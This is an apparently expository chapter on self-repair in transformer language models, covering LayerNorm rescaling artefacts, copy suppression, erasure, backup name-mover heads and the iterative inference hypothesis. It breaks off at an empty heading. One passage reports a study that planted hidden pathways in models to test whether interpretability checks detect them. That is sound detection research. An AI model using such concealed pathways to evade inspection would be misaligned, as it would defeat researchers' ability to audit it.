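A network's output can recover after an ablation even when no later head or neuron changes what it does. Ablation alters the size of the residual stream, and the normalisation step at the end of the network divides by that size. If the stream shrinks, every remaining contribution becomes larger, and the self-repair formula counts the increase as repair. Investigators have to measure this effect before asking what any component is for.

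### How normalisation restores a logit

The simplest case is a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation. This was true of the last-layer heads in which Rushing and Nanda saw repair, because each Pythia layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input.

Apart from a constant that ablation doesn't change, the answer's logit is w·r/S, where r is the final stream, S its size and w the answer's row of the unembedding. Suppose that ablation changes the head's output by ΔH, so that the stream becomes r + ΔH and its size becomes S′. The new logit is

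w·(r + ΔH)/S′ = (S/S′) × (w·r/S) + (S/S′) × (w·ΔH/S).

Here w·r/S is the old logit, and w·ΔH/S is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

If the stream keeps its size, S/S′ is 1 and the logit falls by exactly what the head had added. Suppose instead that the logit is 15, the direct effect changes by −0.5, and the stream shrinks by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, and the self-repair is −0.21 − (−0.5) = 0.29. This offsets more than half of the loss, although every other component produces the same output as before.

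Subtracting ΔDE from both sides of the formula shows what this kind of repair depends on:

repair from rescaling = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE).

For a given amount of shrinkage, the repair depends mostly on the answer's logit and hardly at all on how much the head contributed. If the head in the example had added only 0.2, rescaling would restore 0.02 × 14.8, or about 0.3, and the answer would score higher without the head. Rescaling could therefore explain some of the overshoots that Rushing and Nanda saw on individual tokens.

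Rescaling also doesn't favour the right answer. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it widens whatever gaps already exist, including a wrong token's lead over the right one. Rushing and Nanda point out that one token gains on another by (S/S′ − 1) times the difference between their logits. When S/S′ is 1.02, a lead of 10 logits grows by 0.2, and a lead of 1 grows by only 0.02.

### Why ablation shrinks the stream

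Let h be the head's output and q the sum of everything else in the stream. The squared size of the intact stream is

|q + h|² = |q|² + 2q·h + |h|².

Zero ablation removes the head's output h and leaves the rest of the stream, q, whose squared norm is |q|². This shrinks the stream unless q points against h strongly enough to make 2q·h + |h|² negative. The stream shrinks even if h is orthogonal to q, because it loses the |h|² term. Resample ablation replaces h with another output, which approximately restores |h|² but usually not the overlap q·h, since an output from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way as q. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this overlap is largest when a head strongly promotes the right token, because other components are probably promoting it too.

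They measured S/S′ for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. Among the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded one on 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. Only normalisation could have done this, because nothing else came after the head. The choice of method mattered less for one late head in GPT-2 small, where all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

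### What the 30% figure measures

When a head is further from the output, later components can respond as well. Rushing and Nanda split each head's self-repair into changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in the direct effects of later MLP layers, and a remainder, which they attributed to the final normalisation. The remainder averaged around 30% of the head's original direct effect in many layers of most of the models, with tokens selected and percentages capped as before.

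In their discussion, Rushing and Nanda instead describe normalisation as explaining up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is different from offsetting 30% of the direct effect. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to a logit, that ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.4, and that normalisation supplies 0.3 of the 0.6 restored. Normalisation has then offset 30% of the direct effect but provided half of the repair.

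The caps also affect the figure, because a token counts as 100% even if rescaling restored five times the head's contribution, and as zero if rescaling deepened the loss. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that an average of 30% could partly reflect rescaling that exceeds the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases. They treat the number as a sign that the effect exists and is sizeable, and it doesn't support much more than that.

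### States that no input produces

Normalisation led Rushing and Nanda to suspect other artefacts. Ablation may put a network in a state that no text could produce, and training has not prepared it to behave sensibly there. They thought many apparent repairs might be uninteresting consequences of this.

The most obvious problem is with zero ablation, which McGrath and colleagues note typically takes a network outside its usual range of states unless the network was trained with whole layers randomly switched off. Resample ablation inserts only values that occur naturally, but the resulting combination of values may not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the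 first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues also found that three common ways of altering a model's internal states all moved the states away from their natural distribution.

Such a departure is harmless if it has no effect on later computation. In their account, it is damaging when the altered state activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that natural inputs never use. This could mislead a study of self-repair more thoroughly than normalisation does. A real component would restore the output, and its response would remain after the investigator had corrected for rescaling, but no text would ever trigger it.

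In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out whether researchers could detect them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which interventions relied on them. They ran 1.4 million interventions, most of them designed to switch the model's answer. The natural check, measuring how far the altered state lies from ordinary ones, didn't work. In a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce states closer to ordinary ones than other successful interventions did.

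Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They restricted every later neuron to the range of values it takes when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test identified the planted pathways well when those pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of values was unusual.

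In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. Qwen2.5-7B was a possible exception. When Liu and Chen excluded the directions that normally carry the answer from their search for interventions, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons. These rates come from attempts to change an answer, so they may not hold for ablations, but they are mildly reassuring because much of the evidence for self-repair comes from GPT-2 and Pythia. An investigator could test a compensating neuron the same way, by keeping it within its natural range and checking whether the output still recovers.

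### Correcting for the artefacts

Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, since it tends to change the stream's size the most. They also recommend path patching, which changes a component's output only along a chosen route to later components. The most direct remedy is to freeze normalisation by dividing the ablated stream by S, the size recorded in the intact run. The ratio in the scale formula is then 1, so any repair that remains must come from a component. A frozen run is also artificial, because the network ordinarily never divides one stream by the size of another. Agreement between several methods is therefore better evidence than a result from any one of them.

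Gong and colleagues found this kind of agreement for the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. They scored each head by how much more its removal changed the output after they had removed the three name movers than before. They then used AUC to measure how well the scores picked out the eight documented backups. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.941 with zero ablation and between 0.961 and 0.974 with mean ablation, resample ablation and random values with a matching mean and spread.

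Gong and colleagues then froze the scale at every normalisation step, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. If rescaling had created the backups' high scores, the AUC should have fallen. The backups kept about 81% of the growth in their effects, while the average growth among the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had been raising scores across the network, which made the backups harder to distinguish from other heads.

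They also directly tested whether the backup heads contributed to the recovery. With the name movers removed, they fixed the eight backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact run, and the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. If the heads had not been responding to the ablation, fixing their outputs would have changed nothing.

### Why the estimates differ

Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller role for normalisation. In models that classify statements as true or false, they shifted one or two neurons that encode the classification towards their values on the opposite kind of statement, and measured how the contributions of later neurons changed. If a later neuron contributed E in the intact model and rescaling multiplies every contribution by g, rescaling alone accounts for a change of (g − 1) × E.

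One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributed −2.86 on true statements, so it opposed the correct verdict. Under the strongest push, g was 0.890, so rescaling explains (−0.110) × (−2.86), or about 0.315, of a total change of 6.94. That is 4.5%, the largest share in an audit of three neurons from three model families. In half of the cases Ahmad and colleagues examined, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling alone also can't explain why the Qwen neuron went from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

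| Study | Intervention | Effect attributed to rescaling | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output with its output on other text | Logit restored, as a share of the head's direct effect | About 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | Set the outputs of three name movers to zero | Share of the backups' growth that disappears when the scale is frozen | About 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Push one or two neurons towards their opposite values | Share of the change in a later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |

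These percentages measure different things, so they don't conflict. The interventions also differ, because deleting a component usually shrinks the stream, while pushing a neuron towards its opposite value adds a new signal. If r is the original stream and d is the change caused by the push, the squared size becomes |r|² + 2r·d + |d|². The middle term is negative when the new signal opposes the stream's direction. The last term grows with the square of the push, so a strong enough push makes the stream larger, and normalisation then weakens every contribution. Ahmad and colleagues observed this on true statements in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, where they pushed only one neuron, the stream kept shrinking. They conclude that their audit doesn't carry over to deletions, for which they would still freeze the scale.

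The effect of rescaling also depends on the size of the quantity being measured. Rescaling by 2% adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, but it changes a contribution of −2.86 by less than 0.06. Rescaling can therefore matter for the recovery of the whole output but be negligible for the response of one neuron. The low figure from Ahmad and colleagues is good evidence that their neurons really respond, but it doesn't show that normalisation contributes little when someone deletes a head and measures the logit.

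### Models without LayerNorm

Another way to remove the artefact is to use a network that doesn't rescale its stream. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such networks from all four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). They replaced the measured size of the stream with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement so it could adjust. Removing every step at once ruined the model, but the gradual method raised the prediction loss by only about 0.03 to 0.10 on a filtered version of The Pile. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extended the approach to a model of similar size with a different attention function, replacing all 25 normalisation steps, which raised the loss by 0.0087.

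In these networks S is a constant, so the first term of the scale formula vanishes. Baroni and colleagues confirmed this by measuring each head's contribution in GPT-2 small in two ways. They calculated what the head adds at the original scale, and they subtracted its output from the final stream and recomputed the last normalisation step. In the original model the two results differed, on average, by 49% of the typical size of the second. In the model without LayerNorm they were identical. The 49% is a further indication of how much final rescaling matters when a head is deleted, but it isn't an estimate of repair, because it ignores sign and so includes cases in which rescaling made the loss worse.

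Components can still respond to one another in models without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and found it no more accurate in these models than in models with LayerNorm. Other nonlinear parts of the network must therefore cause most of its errors.

One kind of component, the confidence neuron, did stop working without LayerNorm. Confidence neurons are in the last MLP layer. Their large outputs affect all the logits about equally, and they adjust the model's confidence by changing the size of the residual stream. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the three main ones increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Such a neuron could respond to an ablation elsewhere by changing the stream's size, and the resulting repair would be attributed to normalisation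 under Rushing and Nanda's method.

No one appears to have measured self-repair in the models without LayerNorm. The experiment would be fairly easy, because Baroni and colleagues released those models along with controls that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of extra training. An investigator could remove the name movers from both versions of GPT-2 small and compare how far the right name's lead falls. A similar fall in both would mean that rescaling had little to do with the recovery, while a larger fall without LayerNorm would suggest how much of the recovery came from rescaling. The controls are essential because the extra training might change the backup heads. The comparison would still be imperfect, since the models without LayerNorm are overconfident and no longer give the first token in a text an unusually large internal state. Gong and colleagues' frozen-scale result suggests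 that most of the backup heads' response would remain without LayerNorm.

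## Checking whether the compensating parts have another job

Freezing the normalisation scale left most of the backup heads' response in place, so some later components do change what they write after an ablation. To find out why, an investigator can state a rule for what a compensating component does on ordinary text with nothing ablated, then work out what the rule implies once an earlier component stops contributing. If the rule predicts the recovery, a byproduct account is enough to explain it.

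A description of what a compensating part does has to draw on a wide range of text. Wang and colleagues named the negative name movers for their behaviour in one task, where they lower the logit of the right answer. Judged on that task alone, these heads seem either useless or like a reserve for when the name movers fail.

### The ordinary work of head 10.7

*Copy Suppression*, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, describes a more sensible job for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, called copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word by copying it from the context, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, in the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers promote "love" as the next word. At the position of "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more of the probability for "war".

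McDougall and colleagues looked for the sequence in OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a word from the context was among the model's ten leading predictions just before the head acted, the head gave that word its highest or second-highest attention, and the word was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the logit for a second "Adobe", which helps the model predict "passwords". They read the model's predictions partway through by applying the unembedding to the unfinished residual stream, a technique called the logit lens.

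The head's weights support the same description. One part of the weights determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten that the head lowers most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". Another part determines where the head attends. Given a vector representing a prediction of a token, the head attends most strongly to that token in 95.72% of cases. A head that only matched identical words might do this too, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to predict them. But the match was much weaker when McDougall and colleagues used the encoding of a word instead of a prediction of it.

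They then stripped the head of everything except copy suppression. The reduced head could respond only to the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower each token's own logit. To score it, they used KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The share of the head's effect that survives is

1 − (divergence from the normal output with the reduced head) / (divergence with the head's direct effect removed).

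This came to 76.9%. Other ways of measuring the share give quite different figures.

| Measure | Share of the head's effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Change in the output distribution | 76.9% |
| The same, for the 1% of completions where the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Average effect on prediction loss | 82% |
| Size of the change in loss, in either direction | 45% |
| Change in the output distribution, with attention computed only from the predictions in the stream | 25%, or 61% after allowing for related words and fitting two numbers per token |

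The 45% is low partly because the head harms almost as many completions as it helps, mostly by small amounts that copy suppression doesn't explain. So copy suppression describes the head's large, useful effects well and the rest of its behaviour less well. The restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, although head 10.7 scored highest.

### Why removing the copier looks like repair

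In the indirect-object task, the name movers copy the right name into the prediction, and the negative heads then attend to that name and lower its score. If an experimenter ablates the name movers, the negative heads have no strong copied prediction to suppress, so they subtract less. The right name's score therefore falls by less than the name movers had been adding. The rule that describes head 10.7 on ordinary text predicts this recovery, even though damage is not part of the rule.

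McDougall and colleagues checked that the name movers control the negative heads. They replaced the signal from the name movers to the negative heads with its value on sentences that gave no clue to the answer. Before this, the negative heads attended much more to the right name than to the wrong one. Afterwards, the difference in attention fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

Each component's share of the recovery is the change in its direct effect divided by the total change across all later components. The two negative heads together account for 39%. That is a substantial share, but most of the recovery has other sources, and the result covers only one task in one small model.

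The same rule also predicts how the negative heads affect each other. Once head 10.7 has lowered a copied word's logit, head 11.10, one layer later, has less to suppress. Ablating 10.7 should therefore make 11.10 suppress more, and McDougall and colleagues found evidence of this. They could attribute up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss to the route through 11.10. The rule thus predicts less suppression when the copying head is missing and more when the earlier suppressing head is missing, which is good evidence that it describes what the negative heads actually do.

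The rule doesn't explain as easily why head 10.7, in Wang and colleagues' experiment, switched from opposing the right name to favouring it. A head that merely stopped opposing the right name should score zero. But the score is the difference between the two names' logits, so a head that began to lower the wrong name's logit would also appear to favour the right name. Copy suppression could cause this if the wrong name had become the stronger copied prediction, but the 39% figure is not a test of that explanation.

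### Suppression that repairs nothing

A head can lower the logits of copied tokens without contributing to self-repair. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were close together, one head learned to copy numbers and the other learned to lower the logits of those same numbers. The two heads' weights look much like those of a copying head and a copy-suppressing head in GPT-2.

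The two heads work in parallel, however, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output, and removing the copying head wouldn't change what the suppressing head writes. When Urdshals and Urdshals ablated the suppressing head, accuracy didn't change but the model's predictions became slightly less confident, so the head wasn't reducing overconfidence. By contrast, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small spreads probability more evenly. Weights that lower a copied token's score therefore don't show that a head is correcting an error, and we should expect self-repair only if the head also reads the copying head's output.

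*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows how much suppression can help an intact model. In each of three Pythia models, it looks for the head that helps most on the indirect-object task by lowering the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. In Pythia-160M this is head 8.9, which gives 93% of its attention to the second mention of that name. Replacing the head's output with an average reduced the right name's lead of 3.79 logits by 2.66. Doing the same to the corresponding heads in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B reduced the lead by 1.76 and 1.59 logits.

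Benefits of that size on undamaged text can explain why the network has these heads without assuming a repair function. Dahiya and Blondin also found that copying develops before suppression in training, which fits the idea that suppression adjusts what copying produces. But heads that attend to a repeated name could be responding to the repetition itself or to a prediction of the name. Only a response to the prediction would make them subtract less when a copier is removed.

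### Erasure and anti-erasure

MLP layers can produce the same kind of recovery. McGrath and colleagues call it erasure when a later layer partly removes what an earlier one has promoted. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component in the intact model adds x to a logit, and a later one that reads its output adds −0.7x. Deleting the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the formula counts the other 0.7x as self-repair.

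Rushing and Nanda call the disappearance of the subtraction anti-erasure. Anti-erasure occurs only if the later component responds to the earlier one. Suppose instead that a third component, further upstream, causes the earlier component to add x to the logit and the later one to subtract 0.7x. Deleting the earlier component then leaves the subtraction in place, and the logit falls by the full x.

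McGrath and colleagues contrast erasure with true replacement in a toy model. Let u be the input, let x be an early component that copies u, and let the output be x + f, where f is a later component. Under complete erasure, f = −x, so the output is always zero. Under replacement, f is zero while x is intact and becomes u when x is missing, so the output is always u. Ablating x doesn't change the output in either case. But under erasure nothing has taken over from x, because x's signal never reached the output.

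This distinction affects how to interpret the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated an early layer, later attention layers supplied much of the response. When they ablated layer 23, where the response tracked the loss most closely, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less. The image of new heads growing describes this case poorly because most of the recovery is reduced opposition.

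Rushing and Nanda traced anti-erasure to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and, for each token, found the neuron whose direct effect rose most. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, even though its layer as a whole usually raised that logit. A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron offset at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined.

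The neurons that contribute most to the repair vary from token to token. Across the tokens with the most repair in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of them. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link to suppression neurons, which lower the probabilities of groups of related tokens. If so, different prompts would involve different neurons. Changes in the layer also extend beyond the top few neurons, and Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons change by small amounts that largely cancel out.

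The case for a byproduct is weaker here than for head 10.7, because erasure is a relation between a neuron and earlier components, and is little evidence of what the neuron is for. To apply the test fully, an investigator would need a rule for when each neuron subtracts on ordinary text, and evidence that the rule predicts the size of the recovery. McGrath and colleagues warn that such rules may be hard to state in terms of the text, because erasing layers respond to the model's own computations.

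### Routine correction between layers

Erasure may be part of the normal operation of many newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of the seven model families examined, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. The opposition was absent at the start of training, and in one 7-billion-parameter model it began to appear about a fifth of the way through.

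Patrawala and colleagues estimated how a layer responds to small changes along different directions in the stream. Along the main directions of the previous layer's output, the responses fell into two groups, one that cancelled the change almost completely and another that reinforced it by about half. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that the context rules out. For the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", the candidates might include "hundred", "thousand" and "million". The researchers did not test this suggestion, but if it is right, erasure has a useful job in every forward pass.

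It can't be the general explanation of self-repair, though. GPT-2, the family in which researchers discovered self-repair, is one of the two families in which they found no such opposition between neighbouring layers. Either the erasure in GPT-2 is too specific to show up in a comparison of whole layers, or self-repair has different causes in different models.

### What inhibits the backup heads

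The backup name movers have to be considered separately because they add to the right name after an ablation, while the negative heads and erasing neurons subtract less. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads and negative heads respond to the name movers in opposite ways.

| Head | When name movers have copied a name | Effect of attending to a name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |
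| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |

In the intact model, the name movers' output thus inhibits the backup heads. Removing that output lets the backup heads attend to the right name and copy it. McDougall and colleagues found this inhibition in the weights by combining what a name mover writes about each of 141 names with the part of a later head's weights that determines where it attends. Backup heads tended to avoid attending to the name that the name mover had just copied.

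One direction in the stream, given by the name's row of the unembedding, corresponds to how strongly the model is already predicting the name. McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the name movers' output as the later heads read it, with the normalisation scale frozen. Most backup heads' contributions hardly changed, so the signal they respond to must lie mainly in other directions. In a further test, they added extra copies of a name mover's output to the backups' input. Extra copies of the prediction direction alone did not produce the steady fall in attention they had expected.

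This is evidence against the simplest kind of controller, one that responds to the answer's current logit. The backups could still be responding to some other sign that a name mover has acted, but nobody has identified one. The same gap affects the account of head 10.7, whose attention also depends slightly more on the other directions than on the prediction itself.

Rushing and Nanda found that some of the backup heads move names in more general text even without ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names. The researchers infer that both kinds of head respond to the same cue, and that the name movers usually act on it before the backups can.

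The transplant is less independent of the original finding than it looks. As Rushing and Nanda note, giving a later head an earlier stream is equivalent to deleting every attention head and MLP layer in between. That includes name movers, so the backups would be expected to activate. The experiment also shows that the backups can activate without anything from the intervening layers.

The ordinary job of a backup head therefore seems to be to move a name when no earlier head has done so. That rule predicts the recovery, but it is close to a description of a backup, whereas an investigator can describe the ordinary job of head 10.7 without mentioning missing components. For the backup heads, the usual test can't separate the job from repair unless someone finds out why the earlier heads leave names unmoved on ordinary text. If a name mover should have acted in those cases and failed, covering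 for failure is part of the backups' normal work. If different heads specialise in different contexts, the backups are name movers that the usual test sentences happen to inhibit.

### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda offer a more general explanation for heads like these, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream at each layer holds a provisional guess at the next token, and the layer changes that guess to reduce the remaining error. In name moving, an early component signals that a name needs moving, and the first capable head moves it and signals that the task is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the original signal persists and a later head responds to it. Self-repair would then be a side effect of many layers being able to do the same work.

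The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, studied networks in which each block adds its output F(h) to the current state h, much as a transformer layer adds to the residual stream. If the additions are small, the final loss is approximately

loss at the current state + the sum, over the remaining blocks, of F(h) · ∂L/∂h,

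where ∂L/∂h is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training reduces the loss, so it encourages each block to make its term negative, which means moving the state downhill. On a standard image dataset, the blocks' outputs did point downhill on average, and most clearly in the later blocks. The earliest blocks made large changes to the state instead, and removing them ruined two of the four networks tested.

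This result fits two versions of the hypothesis, and only the second predicts self-repair. In the first, a block adds useful evidence regardless of how good the current guess is. For example, a block that always adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit lowers the loss, but it still adds only 0.5 after an earlier block is removed, so it repairs nothing. In the second, the size of a block's contribution depends on the error that remains.

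A step of exact gradient descent would have this property. If a model gives the right token probability p, the derivative of the usual loss, −log p, with respect to that token's logit is p − 1, so a downhill step raises the logit in proportion to 1 − p. If an ablation lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, 1 − p rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the push becomes four times as large. Jastrzębski and colleagues showed that blocks move in roughly this direction, but their measurement of direction doesn't show that the size of each step adjusts in this way.

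Evidence that language models revise their guesses has the same limitation. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top-ranked tokens in early layers tend to be common words, and that roughly 60–80% of these early guesses differ from the final layer's choice. Later layers clearly improve on the early guesses, but they could do this by adding information about the context, without responding to how wrong the guesses were.

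The best evidence for the version that predicts repair comes from what Rushing and Nanda call self-repressing heads. They added a head's output to the stream that feeds the same head, then ran the head again. For head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium, the direct effect shrank, and it shrank further when they added three or five times the output. The head behaves as though its task were already partly done. Some of the drop may come from normalisation, since a large added vector makes everything else in the head's input relatively smaller. Other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to reduce remaining error.

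Some parts of language models don't seem to work iteratively. Rushing and Nanda's impression is that nothing repairs induction heads, and that the same is true of previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. They suggest that models use these basic operations so often that some heads are dedicated to them. The heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name are another exception, because their work depends on a particular sequence of steps across layers, and a later layer can't easily repeat it once the name movers have acted.

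*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, treats iterative inference and specialised circuits as compatible, which seems right given this mixture. It also cites self-repair as support for iterative inference. That is reasonable, but using iterative inference to explain self-repair would then be circular unless there were other evidence for the hypothesis.

### Whether iterative inference is error-correcting control

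If each layer's contribution depends on the remaining error, iterative inference is a form of error-correcting control. No layer has access to the true next token, so the target has to be whatever prediction the context supports. Such a layer would respond to an ablation for the same reason it responds to a poor guess on ordinary text.

This makes iterative inference a rival to a different claim, that training selected the later parts to replace damaged ones. A layer can offset damage without having been selected to do so, just as a thermostat can offset the heat lost through a broken window. If layers only add evidence at a fixed rate, they are not controllers, and iterative inference has no bearing on self-repair.

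Copy suppression fits the idea of control less well. Head 10.7 lowers copied words whether or not they are right, and in the indirect-object task it lowers the right answer. If the head regulates anything, it is the strength of copied predictions. The right name would then recover after an ablation because the head has less to suppress, not because the head is moving the name back towards a correct value.

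Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output from zero to twice its normal size and measured the next layer's response. The next layer opposed this output almost in proportion to its size, and when they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector. These results don't settle the matter for whole layers, because they could come from either a controller with a fixed target or a standing coupling in a layer that also adds something similar of its own, based on earlier parts of the stream. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that the reversal may come from a separate mechanism, and that removing or doubling a layer's output puts the model in states that it doesn't normally enter.

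### What another job leaves open

When a component's ordinary job predicts the recovery, an investigator no longer needs a repair function to explain it. But the component may still have a repair function, because a part can have more than one selected function. For example, someone who watched a self-closing door in an office corridor for a year would conclude that it keeps out draughts, and could correctly predict that it would also hold back smoke. Yet the builder may have fitted it because of the fire regulations. The door's everyday job would then predict its behaviour in a fire without explaining why it was installed.

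Head 10.7 could be similar. Copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text, so it would have been worth learning even if nothing in the network ever failed. This removes the main reason to think training selected the head for repair, but it doesn't show that repair made no contribution. McDougall and colleagues draw a related distinction between why a head forms and the main way it reduces loss in the finished model.

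An investigator could look for a second function where a component compensates more than its ordinary job predicts. For head 10.7, this would mean replacing the head with the reduced version that only suppresses copies, ablating the name movers, and measuring how much of the head's contribution to the recovery survives. If nearly all of it survived, there would be no need to propose a repair function for that head. A large shortfall would suggest some further behaviour, possibly in the quarter of the head's effect that copy suppression doesn't cover. The investigator would then have to find out whether that behaviour has an ordinary use of its own.

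## Testing whether the response fits the part that was removed

Describing what backup name movers ordinarily do doesn't settle what they are for, because their ordinary job is so close to standing in for another head. An investigator can still check how well their response fits the part that was removed. If these heads replace missing name movers, they should respond to the removal of name movers in particular, and preventing that response should make the output worse. If ablation is instead a general disturbance to which some heads are more sensitive than others, similar changes should appear whatever the investigator removes, and preventing them need not make the output worse.

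### Measuring each head twice

Gong and colleagues call their way of scoring heads conditional co-ablation. Let P be the set of primary components and u another head. The score is

growth(u) = size of (logits without P − logits without P and u) − size of (normal logits − logits without u).

The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model and then averaging over prompts. A uniform shift in the logits therefore counts as zero, and changes to very unlikely tokens hardly count. A head scores above zero if it matters more after P is removed, and zero if it matters equally with and without P, however important it is.

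With the three name movers of GPT-2 small as P, this score gave the AUC of 0.94 for picking out the documented backups. Ranking the same 141 heads by their effects in the intact network gave only 0.60. Ranking them by their effects in the damaged network gave 0.76, because heads that were important all along also ranked high. Even with the growth score, only four of the eight documented backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and six were among the top twenty.

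### Dormant backups

Better measurements of the intact network would not necessarily help. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same ablation effect for as long as the primary component is working. Their proof constructs a network in which the answer receives a contribution of

[q + (1 − q) × b] × w,

where q is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is missing, b is 1 when the backup is active and 0 when it is ablated, and w is the amount at stake. The irrelevant part doesn't appear in the formula.

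| | Nothing further ablated | Backup ablated | Irrelevant part ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary component present | w | w | w |
| Primary component removed | w | 0 | w |

The backup and the irrelevant part differ only in the bottom row, so an investigator can tell them apart only by removing the primary component.

The proof applies to measurements of one part at a time, so comparing parts of the intact network can still reveal a backup. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output strength correlated with that of the name movers, and this ranking identified backup heads with an AUC of 0.93. Real backups also may not be fully dormant. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backup heads' response is a coupling already active in the intact model.

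Correlation is only suggestive evidence, though. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads whose activity correlated, then ablated each group to test whether this did more damage than ablating matched random heads. The groups passed this test in two ordinary models with about a billion parameters. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of many alternative subnetworks, the grouping was about three standard deviations above chance, but ablating the grouped heads improved the model's predictions.

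### Where the lost contribution goes

Removing the three name movers lowered the correct name's lead by only 0.28 logits, to 2.29. The direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured before and after the removal show where the remaining lead came from.

| Heads | Contribution in the intact network | After removing the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
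| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups' contribution nearly tripled, but the combined change in the other heads was slightly larger, so the backups are responsible for only about half of the compensation among heads. The other heads include the two negative name movers, to which McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the recovery.

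The backups' response also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. The average strength of the backups' output was 3% above normal with one name mover removed, 8% with two and 15% with three, while random heads stayed within 1% of normal.

### Removing the wrong heads

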